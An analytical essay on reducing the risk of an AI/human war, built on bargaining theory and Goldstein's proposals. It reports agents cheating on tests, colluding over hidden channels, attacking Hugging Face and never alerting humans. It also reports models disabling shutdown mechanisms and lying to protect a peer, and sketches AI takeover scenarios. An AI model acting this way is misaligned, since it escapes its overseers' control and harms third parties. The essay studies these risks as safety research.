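# How to lower the risk of war between AI and humans: capability caps, human-like design, political participation and other proposals

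## What would a war between AI and humans be, and why might it be avoidable?

An AI/human war would be large-scale, sustained violence between artificial intelligence (AI) systems and humans, with each side fighting for its own goals. No such war has taken place. Most researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI treat them as an engineering problem of how to build systems whose goals match people's and how to control the ones whose goals don't. A smaller group draws on the study of war between states. These researchers ask why most human disputes never turn violent, whether the same restraints would hold between humans and AI systems, and what people could change in advance if those restraints would fail. Their proposals include better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities may grow, and property rights and even votes for AI systems.

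The central text is Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025). Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks such a war is fairly likely unless people act to prevent it. He draws his reasons and most of his remedies from a standard theory of why states fight.

### Which AI, and what counts as war

Goldstein writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work humans do and pursue long-term plans by itself. He assumes these systems have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power.

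He expects conflicting goals because developers give an AI system its goals indirectly, by rewarding it during training, and the system may learn a goal that earned the reward other than the one they intended. A goal that looked right in training may also lead to different behavior in new situations. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and freedom of action, and humans want to keep control of both. A system whose goals conflict with what humans want is called "misaligned". Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what others will do and plan around it. Nothing in the list requires an AI system to be conscious.

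Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. This includes both wars between states and civil wars. The AI side could be a single system, a swarm of identical copies, or a government of many different AIs, though whether AI systems could really act together is a separate question. He thinks the structure of the game matters more than the makeup of the players.

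The definition is broad, but because it requires a war to be "sustained", an attack that disabled humanity in an afternoon would hardly count. Neither would a slow, nonviolent loss of jobs and influence. A measure that prevents war may do nothing about either of these outcomes.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

The underlying theory is the bargaining model of war, whose best-known statement is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Wars are destructive, and both sides know it beforehand. They would therefore do better to agree on a division that reflects their chances in a war, and to keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred. It is not enough to say that a state expected to gain from war, or that there was no world government to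 stop it.

*War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), gives a version with simple arithmetic. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a share d of the pot whoever wins, and the winner takes all that remains. So A can expect p(1 − d) from war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).

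A will accept any peaceful share of at least p(1 − d). B insists on keeping at least (1 − p)(1 − d), and will therefore let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The shares between those two limits form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) = d.

The room for a deal equals what the war would destroy, whatever A's chance of winning.

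Goldstein uses the figures p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. These add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, A expects 0.24 from war and B expects 0.56, so the acceptable shares for A run from 0.24 to 0.44. The range is as wide as before, so a weaker party can still have peace, but on worse terms.

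Fearon needs three assumptions for this result, and they are not equally safe when one of the parties is an AI.

- There is a true probability of victory, and both sides know that there is one, even if their estimates of it differ. This carries over without trouble.
- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon finds this plausible because state leaders normally want to hold on to territory and power. There is no comparable record for AI systems, and a system that preferred an even chance of everything to a certain half might turn down deals that a government would take.
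- The parties can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, since they can add money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell adds a complication that matters more here, which is that keeping the peace can be expensive. The simple model leaves this out. A state may have to arm itself indefinitely to deter an attack, and if that costs more than a war to remove the threat, it may prefer the war. If deterrence used up a quarter of the pot, 0.75 would be left to divide, which is less than the 0.8 that would survive the fighting in the example above. A peace with AI that depended on permanent and expensive vigilance could fail in this way even if both sides understood each other perfectly.

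The theory's predictive power is also limited. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war happened is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads. Measures based on this theory can at most change the probability of war.

### What blocks a deal, and what Goldstein would do about it

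Goldstein thinks three obstacles to a bargain would be unusually large between humans and AI. The two sides may disagree about who would win, and so demand more in total than there is to divide (an information failure). AI may keep getting stronger, so that humans cannot trust it to keep an agreement later and are tempted to strike while they still can (a power shift). The two sides may also lack the obvious markers, such as borders, cities and civilians, that human enemies use to limit a war (missing focal points).

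The missing landmarks differ from the other two causes because, by Goldstein's own account, they do more to explain why a war would escalate than why it would begin. *Conflict*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), also applies bargaining theory to AI and lists power shifts and information problems, but its remaining factor is stakes that cannot be divided. Leaving that factor out does little to weaken Goldstein's account, because Powell shows that even when the stakes are indivisible, both sides would prefer some arrangements to war, and that the real difficulty is getting them to keep to one.

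From these causes, and a few lesser ones, Goldstein derives a long list of measures.

| Obstacle to peace | Measures Goldstein proposes |
|---|---|
| The sides disagree about who would win | Better tests of AI abilities, above all those that matter in war; research into how AI systems work inside; war games involving AI; AI that analyzes data much as humans do |
| AI grows stronger over time | Limits on how fast AI capabilities grow; no recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next) |
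| The sides share no landmarks for limiting a war | AI with a structure, and perhaps a body, like a human's; a clear line between civilian and military AI; published "price lists" that match, say, each city with a computing cluster; a territory for AI, such as Antarctica |
| AI systems join forces against humans | Many different AI designs that think in different ways; AI systems with a loyalty to existing human states; stronger states in place of weak ones, or a promise to intervene against an AI revolution in a weak state |
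| Humans despise or underrate AI | Social norms that give AI basic moral consideration and acknowledge that it can act on its own |
| Peace is worth too little | More trade between humans and AI, with property and contract rights for AI systems |
| AI has no democratic government | Citizenship for AI in existing democracies, or a new democratic AI state |

The last row rests on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight one another.

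The proposals share an idea Goldstein calls cultural alignment. Technical work on alignment tries to give an AI system the right goals, but he would rather build institutions that make cooperation worthwhile whatever the system's goals are. This approach is attractive because nobody yet has a reliable way to instill the right goals, and these measures can be adopted without one.

Still, the list is closer to a research agenda than to a plan. Goldstein gives most proposals only a sentence or two and doesn't estimate their cost or effect. Some of them also conflict. He suggests creating an AI state, but elsewhere suggests ways to stop one from forming. He wants AI systems to reason like humans, but also to reason so differently from one another that they cannot coordinate.

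The theory also leaves out two familiar causes of war. Some leaders misjudge the damage a war will do, and others benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer. Fearon sets both causes aside, though he considers the second very important in practice. Goldstein mentions that politicians might start a war on AI to distract from lost jobs. Better tests or slower growth would do little to stop a politician who expected to gain from a war.

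### Is there anyone to bargain with?

Some critics reject the whole approach. On their view an AI disaster would resemble a hurricane or an asteroid, and nobody negotiates with those.

Goldstein's definition answers part of this. It excludes systems that cannot predict how humans will respond to them and adjust their plans accordingly, though such systems may still be dangerous. It is also plausible that an AI could negotiate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) point to CICERO, a Meta system that plays the board game Diplomacy better than the average human. CICERO persuades human players to form alliances and then breaks them, which is good evidence that an AI can strike a bargain but also a warning that it may not keep one.

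The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that the theory requires only three things. The two parties must be able to want different things, each must be able to make the other better or worse off, and the way they divide resources must depend on what each would have if cooperation broke down. They don't have to negotiate formally, and the AI only has to behave as if it had goals, whatever goes on inside it. If that is right, the theory doesn't apply to an asteroid, because it wants nothing and humans have nothing to offer it. It also wouldn't apply to an AI that humans could no longer help or hurt.

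Goldstein also argues that the belief that nobody can bargain with AI could help cause a war, at least where the belief is false. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, and he expects some of them to keep assuming that AI is docile after it no longer is. These people would see no need for a deal, because they put their chance of winning at 1. In the example above, they would expect 0.8 from war, while an AI that put its own chance at one half would hold out for 0.4. These demands add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole pot, so no division could satisfy both sides.

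### An AI far stronger than humans

Goldstein concedes that a side that is overwhelmingly stronger has little reason to bargain. People don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, because they lose almost nothing by stepping on it.

If p is now the AI's chance of winning, the AI will accept nothing below p(1 − d), so humans can keep at most 1 − p(1 − d) in any deal. When the AI is certain to win, that maximum equals d. Humans might then keep up to a fifth of the pot if fighting would destroy a fifth of it, but the AI would have no reason to leave them anything if fighting would destroy nothing. In this extreme case, humans are protected by the losses that war would cause the AI, and Goldstein's point about the ants is that these losses shrink toward zero as the gap in power widens.

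He therefore limits his argument to what he calls a wide middle of AI capabilities. Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels of power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, however much the interests of the two conflict; GPT-4's owner, for example, could turn it off instantly. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. Moderate-power systems have some chance of escaping or defeating human control but would run a real risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein say that law and policy can make much difference only for moderate-power systems, which they expect to dominate in the short and medium term. They add that even a superintelligent AI might stay in this class for as long as it gained more from human work than from getting rid of humans.

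It is unclear how wide the moderate range of AI abilities is, but Goldstein's own argument gives some reason to think it is narrow. He fears that AI abilities might jump suddenly, or that AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate, because either could shift power and make war more likely. Both could also move AI through the moderate range quickly, which would shorten the period in which his remedies apply.

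An AI beyond that range might not take everything, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants what they own or produce, then considers what it would do as humans lose their defenses one at a time. If humans can punish theft, the AI trades. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI limits what it takes so that they stay. If there is no rival, a patient AI still acts like a sensible autocrat and leaves people enough to keep producing. If the AI has no lasting interest in humanity, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay for them in advance. The worst outcome requires a shortsighted AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

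This is a useful correction to the idea that a powerful AI with bad goals must cause human extinction. But once humans can no longer punish theft, every restraint in the series depends on the AI wanting something humans make. If the AI's own machines could make the same things at lower cost, it would have no reason to protect human production or pay for it. Thompson also accepts that human welfare falls at each step.

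### A peace that leaves humans worse off

That last concession points to a problem that the bargaining model leaves out, because the model compares peace with war and not with the way people live now.

Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war against humans, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. On average, fighting would leave the AI with 72 percent of the original resources and humans with 8 percent. Both sides would therefore do better under a peaceful deal that gives humans between 8 and 28 percent. But if humans control nearly everything today, any such deal would be an enormous loss for them, unless AI has meanwhile made the total several times larger.

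Mohseni builds a model around this comparison. In it, an AI that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over it. Their leverage is the output the AI would lose without human labor and infrastructure, plus the damage humans could do to it if cooperation failed. Mohseni measures both as shares of the AI's maximum output, and their sum must exceed the share of all resources that humans need to live as well as before.

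In the model's worked example, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need a fifth of them to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that would lose 10 percent of its output without humans, and another 5 percent through the damage they could do, will leave them at most 15 percent of the resources. The two sides may well reach a deal, but it will leave humans poorer than before. Even an AI that depends heavily on humans may leave them little if it has the upper hand in bargaining, since it only has to give them enough to keep them working.

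Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that both kinds of leverage will shrink as AI improves, because AI will need humans less and any given amount of damage will be a smaller share of what it can produce. AI might still need humans if new tasks for them kept appearing. Mohseni also grants that an AI able to get everything it wants without touching anything humans have would leave them no worse off. That seems unlikely for an AI with open-ended goals, which could outbid people for land, energy and materials without attacking anyone.

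Goldstein doesn't answer this directly, because his paper is about whether there will be a war, not the terms of peace. His closest reply is the case for trade, which he and Salib develop at length. They argue that trade increases the total to be shared, and that human work may keep its value for longer than most people expect, even beside an AI that is better at everything. They admit that the rights they propose will do little good once that value is gone. Mohseni answers that what humans contribute has to be worth more to the AI than the share they need, so having some value is not enough.

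So a measure can prevent war and still leave humans with bad terms, and it makes sense to judge each one on those terms too. The objections also show how powerful an AI must be for the measures to be worth discussing. It must be too strong for humans to switch off but still have something substantial to lose by fighting, either because it needs what humans supply or because they can hurt it. Ordinary control is enough for a weaker AI, while neither a treaty nor a right to vote would give a stronger one a reason to hold back, and human safety would then depend on whether it cared about people.

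## Could AI systems fight as one side, and should they be kept from joining forces?

So far, "the AI" has been one of two players in the bargaining model, but rival companies build many AI systems, which work for millions of different users. A common objection to the idea of an AI/human war is that these systems have no government to gather forces, decide to attack or agree to stop. If so, people might face crimes and accidents involving AI, but not an AI enemy.

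### From a strike to a government

Goldstein replies that AI systems need only enough collective decision-making to build up power that can compete with a human state's. Digital tools might make this fairly easy. AI systems could use online polls to find out what they jointly want, pool money in cryptocurrencies without a human government's help, and launch cyberattacks to punish those that don't cooperate.

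He imagines this organization starting small and growing. AI workers might strike against a company that employs them. Later they might jointly fund something that benefits them all, such as research on AI capabilities, and adopt voting rules for joint decisions. They might then raise money for a police force to protect them from hostile humans and rogue AI systems. Once that force could hold off a small state, it could also enforce taxes, and the AI systems would have most of what makes a government. Very large AI corporations could end up in a similar position if they protected AI systems' interests and controlled enough resources.

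War might also break out without AI systems joining forces. Most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war deaths, and AI systems that lived under human governments with few rights would have a reason to rebel. Goldstein thinks even poorly coordinated systems could disrupt a government through guerrilla warfare. He worries most about states with weak political institutions, which are especially prone to civil war. A successful revolt in one of them could create an AI state, which might later fight human states.

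The story lacks a reason for AI systems to make sacrifices for one another's benefit. Research that helps every AI system also helps the ones that contributed nothing, so each has an incentive to leave the work to the others. Human groups often fail to cooperate for this reason. Whether AI systems would fail too is partly an empirical question, and there is now some evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

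In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, through a set of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the fullest independent account of the incident.

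The agents apparently wanted to pass their tests by cheating, and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scoring worked. They were not rebelling or making political demands. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring system, 89 as searching for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as expressing a wish to help their peers or the group.

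The agents' organization is more relevant to Goldstein's argument than their motive. They went straight to producing shared goods, without a strike. They built common tools, divided up the work and handed over their notes when their time was running out. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also had conventions for claiming a resource, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, which is at least the start of collective decision-making. They had no taxes or police, but they put pressure on one another.

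Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tests but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so they had less to lose. But one agent that still had a very large budget, and also thought its chances were poor, agreed to end its run early after others urged it to.

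Observers took this seriously. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR employee who did not take part in the investigation, as calling the agents a "complex mini-society". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That seems a fair judgment of how well the agents could organize, but it is harder to accept if it also means they were close to wanting a takeover.

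There are several reasons not to generalize too quickly. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, so they had little reason for conflict. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain part of the behavior. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it and could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents.

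The group was also fragile. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators could not establish why. Activity fell sharply even before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki. They shared answers to a timed research task and ways around their restrictions. The site's researchers believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see only the posts, not the reasoning behind them, so they know less about why these agents cooperated.

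### Cooperation in controlled experiments

Language models look less united in laboratory games. In a public goods game, each player can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested a range of language models in repeated public goods games and found that those trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less. *CoopEval* (2026) found that every modern model it tested, large or small, did not cooperate in simple social dilemmas unless the experimenters added a mechanism to support cooperation. These results are hard to reconcile with the swarm of agents that gave up their own test runs for one another.

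Part of the explanation may be that the agents in the swarm were nearly identical. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The eight modern models defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions at each level. Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0 percent but always cooperated once the figure reached 60 to 80 percent, depending on the model.

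Their reasoning was mostly selfish. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player that cooperates alone gets nothing. A model that expects the other to match its choice with probability q, and otherwise to defect, can expect 2q from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate whenever q is above one half. It can therefore choose to cooperate without caring about the other model, as long as it believes the other is likely enough to think the same way.

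The effect has limits. GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a player it had been told was 100 percent similar, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent but never at 100. Cooperation also became very difficult with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues have a formula that suggests why. Suppose each of n players expects every other player to copy any change it makes with probability b. In equilibrium, a player's payoff can still fall short of what the best common strategy would give it by as much as

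R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. With b = 0.8, the possible shortfall is 20 percent of R for two players but about 87 percent for ten. Similarity alone therefore can't explain why hundreds of agents cooperated in July. The shared task, the low cost of helping and the training to collaborate probably mattered as well.

Other experiments gave models a private channel. *Colosseum* (2026) gave one to two agents in a larger group that was supposed to work together. The pair gained some advantage over the rest in 58 percent of the models without being told to collude, and in 79 percent when told to. The 58 percent figure is weak evidence, since any gain counted and random variation alone could produce one in nearly half the models. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered players a secret channel in a bluffing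 game. Over 31 games, two players that accepted it exchanged 1,869 messages, in which they planned moves against players outside the alliance and wrote of "unbreakable" bonds.

In a later stage of Goldstein's story, AI systems protect one another, and there is some sign of that too. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that eight models from six developers acted to save another model from shutdown without being asked. They disabled shutdown mechanisms, gave false answers and tried to copy the other model to a different computer. Rates of this behavior reached 99 percent when the other model had been cooperative in the past. The researchers do not claim to know why. They told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human behavior in their training data or avoiding harm to other agents in general, and that "something resembling AI solidarity" was also possible. Solidarity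 is the most worrying of these explanations because, unlike a general reluctance to cause harm, it might not protect humans as well.

The evidence suggests that AI systems could act as one side. Copies with a common task can organize quickly, and separate models can form alliances when they have a reason to. But there is no good evidence yet that systems with different makers and goals would stay together through a long conflict, as a war would require.

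### Keeping AI systems divided

Goldstein's main proposal for keeping AI systems from joining forces is to have many AI architectures that think in very different ways. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob would win if everyone rushed him, but nobody wants to be one of the six who get shot, so a mob that can't coordinate stays where it is. AI systems that couldn't predict or understand one another might likewise fail to act together.

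The results on similarity partly support this, since most of the models cooperated only when they believed the other player was like them. But that belief may not match how similar the players actually are. When models judged another model's similarity by reading its reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar, and some responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. AI systems with varied designs could therefore still cooperate as if they were all alike.

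The Hugging Face agents show another weakness. A gun with six bullets can hold back twenty people because each of them wants to live, but it would not hold back a group whose members volunteer to go first. An AI system that expects its copies to carry on may have little reason to fear its own end.

Variety is also expensive, because each new model has to be trained, while developers can run millions of copies of one they already have. Users also want the few most capable models. Even models from different companies make similar mistakes, partly because they learn from overlapping data. Some variety may still be worth paying for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists uniformity as a danger in itself, because identical systems can all fail at once. It also points out that some safety schemes rely on AI systems to watch one another, and collusion would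 defeat these schemes.

Goldstein would also give each AI system a strong national identity, perhaps with some political and legal rights, up to citizenship. A system that identified with France or Japan would be less likely to join an AI government. This sits awkwardly with his wider aim of finding institutions that work whatever an AI system's goals are, because loyalty is a goal and somebody would have to instill it. The July incident is discouraging on this point. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, yet very few held back. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. National loyalty would also put AI systems on opposite sides of human wars, and that harm might outweigh the benefit.

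His last proposal concerns weak states. He cites research suggesting that the present international order helps them survive and so leads to more civil wars. One remedy would be to change international norms so that stronger states could intervene in weaker ones or absorb them. The other, which is much less drastic, is for the international community to promise to intervene against any AI revolt. That promise has to be believable, and governments often hesitate to send troops into other countries' civil wars. The promise could also give a powerful state a pretext for invading a neighbor. And an AI revolt would need a great deal of computing power, so it may not start in a poor state with few data centers.

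### Who could make a promise for AI?

If these measures worked, they would make AI less likely to win a war, which would reduce the share it could demand in a peace deal. But a peace deal requires someone who can hold all the AI systems to it, and a divided AI population has no one who can do that.

Suppose humans reached separate agreements with ten independent AI groups, and each had a 95 percent chance of keeping its agreement. The chance that all ten did so would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With fifty groups it would be below 8 percent. A single breach matters little if one group can do only minor damage, but if any of them could cause a catastrophe, humans would have to stay on guard against all of them. The burden of doing so is one of the things that can make a peace not worth keeping.

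Some of Goldstein's other measures would still work if AI systems didn't act as one side. Humans can test AI systems and limit their growth through the companies that build them, and a contract binds only the AI system that signs it. Measures that require restraint from AI systems as a group would work less well. These include agreed limits on fighting, a border with an AI state and a settlement to end a war. Threatening to destroy a computing cluster in retaliation for an attack on a city makes little sense if the systems in the cluster had no influence over the attackers.

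Variety among AI systems would also make it harder for humans to build trust with them. Copies of one model are likely to behave alike, so humans who had seen some of them keep an agreement would have learned something about the rest. But if one copy found a reason to break the agreement, the others probably would too. With many different designs, humans would be less exposed to a sudden betrayal by all of them at once, but would have to build trust with each design separately.

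The message board shows that the ability to make promises is closely tied to the ability to fight. One agent asked the others whether it could email an outside researcher, received a veto and obeyed it. Another had promised to risk its own run in an experiment and then tried to put it off, but apparently gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its promise. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent an order. Humans negotiating with AI would also want vetoes that are obeyed, pressure to keep promises and proof of who is speaking, but the agents used these to run their cheating projects more efficiently.

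Even there the rules often failed. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead with a risky plan, and another complained that many agents were ignoring a request to wait. An AI population can evidently be organized enough to attack but too disorganized to guarantee that it will stop. This is worse for humans than a population that is either scattered or disciplined, and trying to keep AIs divided could produce it if the policy only partly worked.

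The case for keeping AI systems divided is therefore strongest while humans can still shut down any group that gets out of hand, because they don't yet need that group's promises. The case weakens as separate groups become able to do serious damage on their own, which is a reason to prefer divisions that people can undo. If humans ever need AI systems to choose a representative, they can lift restrictions on communication more easily than they can remove differences in design or loyalty. But AI systems can also get around those restrictions more easily, as the agents in July did.

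## Would better measurement of AI capabilities prevent war?

Better testing is the least demanding measure on Goldstein's list. It doesn't require anyone to slow down, give up territory or let AI vote, and companies already test their AI systems for other reasons. Goldstein hopes that testing would help humans and AI agree more closely on who would win a war, making it easier to reach a deal. This can only help prevent wars that start from a disagreement about each side's chance of winning, and the bargaining model shows how large that disagreement has to be to cause a war.

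### How much disagreement is too much

The simple version of the model gives both sides the same estimate of A's chance of winning. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance at pA, while B puts A's chance at pB. War would still destroy a share d of the pot. A then holds out for at least pA(1 − d), and B for at least (1 − pB)(1 − d). No division can satisfy both if these demands add up to more than 1, which happens when

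pA − pB > d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2, the gap between the two sides' estimates has to exceed 0.25 to rule out a deal. Suppose A thinks it would win 70 percent of the time and B thinks A would win 40 percent of the time. A demands 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and B demands 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so there is no deal. If a test persuaded B to raise its estimate of A's chance to 50 percent, B would demand only 0.40 and the total would fall to 0.96. The two sides could then make peace while still disagreeing by 20 points, because testing only has to bring their estimates close enough together for a deal.

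How closely the two sides must agree on their chances of winning depends on how destructive the war would be. If it would destroy 5 percent of what they are fighting over, a gap of about 5 percentage points between their estimates is enough to rule out a deal. If it would destroy half, the gap would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Disagreement is therefore most dangerous when both sides expect a war that destroys little, such as a quick campaign of cyberattacks that leaves the power stations and data centers intact for the winner.

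Only optimism does this damage, since pessimism lowers what each side demands. If A put its chance of winning at 0.4 and B put A's chance at 0.7, their demands would add up to just 0.56, leaving 0.44 to bargain over instead of the 0.2 left when they agree on the odds. Two pessimistic sides can therefore make peace more easily than two well-informed ones, and an accurate test would make peace somewhat harder for them.

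### Why humans and AI might disagree

Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of an AI/human war would be hard to predict. Nobody can convert a multiple-choice test score into a chance of victory. There are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and the fighting might be over information and networks instead of territory. Some human weapons might be useless, since a biological weapon does nothing to a data center. AI systems learn their strategies in training, so their developers can't look up how a system would fight, and it may behave quite differently outside a test. It may also make decisions far faster than any human commander.

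Uncertainty alone is not enough to cause a war, because two equally unsure sides may still agree on the odds of victory. Goldstein acknowledges this and gives three reasons to expect their estimates to diverge. AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data. Humans may be overconfident because many will keep thinking of AI as a docile tool. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when nobody has a good idea of how strong AI is.

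The point about different conclusions is the most speculative, because AI systems that learn from human writing may also pick up human ways of weighing evidence. The point about overconfidence has more historical support. Goldstein cites the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and, more tentatively, the American invasion of Iraq.

### Can rational enemies both be optimistic?

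One standard explanation for war is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well out of fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey established this explanation in *The Causes of War* (1973), but political scientists disagree about whether it can explain a war between rational opponents.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that two rational sides who started with the same beliefs would never both go to war simply because both were optimistic, as long as either could choose a settlement instead. A bettor should reconsider when a well-informed stranger is eager to take the other side of the bet, and the same reasoning applies to war. Each side has some private information. When B turns out to be willing to fight, A learns that B's information was encouraging and should lower its estimate of its own chances. B should do the same when it sees that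 A is willing.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that this result depends on assuming that either side can prevent the war by itself. In ordinary bargaining, one side makes a demand, and the other can accept it or fight. Because the side making the demand doesn't know exactly how strong its opponent is, it may rationally ask for a lot and accept some risk of war.

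Slantchev and Tarar's version seems closer to the AI case, because either side could act without the other's consent. An AI system might copy itself out of a company's data center, or a government might cut off its power. Fey and Ramsay also require both sides to start with the same beliefs and trust each other's rationality, which is a strong assumption for two kinds of mind with no history of conflict. Someone who thinks AI is only a tool will see its refusal of an offer as a malfunction and learn nothing from it. If so, outside evidence about AI's strength would be more useful than it is between two states, which can learn from each other's refusals.

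### What tests of AI can and cannot show

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to the time a human needs. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who knew the project might need much less time.

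*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It also found that AI capabilities were getting harder to measure.

One difficulty is that AI systems become too capable for the tests. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) shows that models could complete almost all the tasks even in an enlarged set. When few tasks are hard enough for a model, it is difficult to estimate precisely how long a task, measured by the time it takes people, the model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

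Harder tasks are expensive because evaluators have to time humans on them. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks. At METR's doubling rate, a 27-hour horizon would pass 32 hours in less than a month.

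Tests also work best where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The length of task that agents complete about half the time is two to four hours in everyday work at OpenAI, but up to 27 hours on METR's tests.

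Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from figures like these that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do. But both sets of figures could be right, since METR's tasks are self-contained and OpenAI's depend on a lot of context. Still, well-informed humans disagree widely about the same systems, which is discouraging for an attempt to bring humans and AI to within 25 points of each other.

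Even a perfect measurement of an AI's time horizon would not reveal p, its chance of winning a war. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small difference in score may correspond to a huge difference in real ability or to almost none. A negotiator needs to know the size of the gap in ability. METR's original tasks also leave out much of what makes war difficult. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: none involves another agent to compete or coordinate with, few punish mistakes, and few require careful use of scarce resources. War involves other agents, serious consequences for mistakes, and scarce resources, so an AI with a 27-hour horizon might have a 10 percent chance of winning one or a 60 percent chance.

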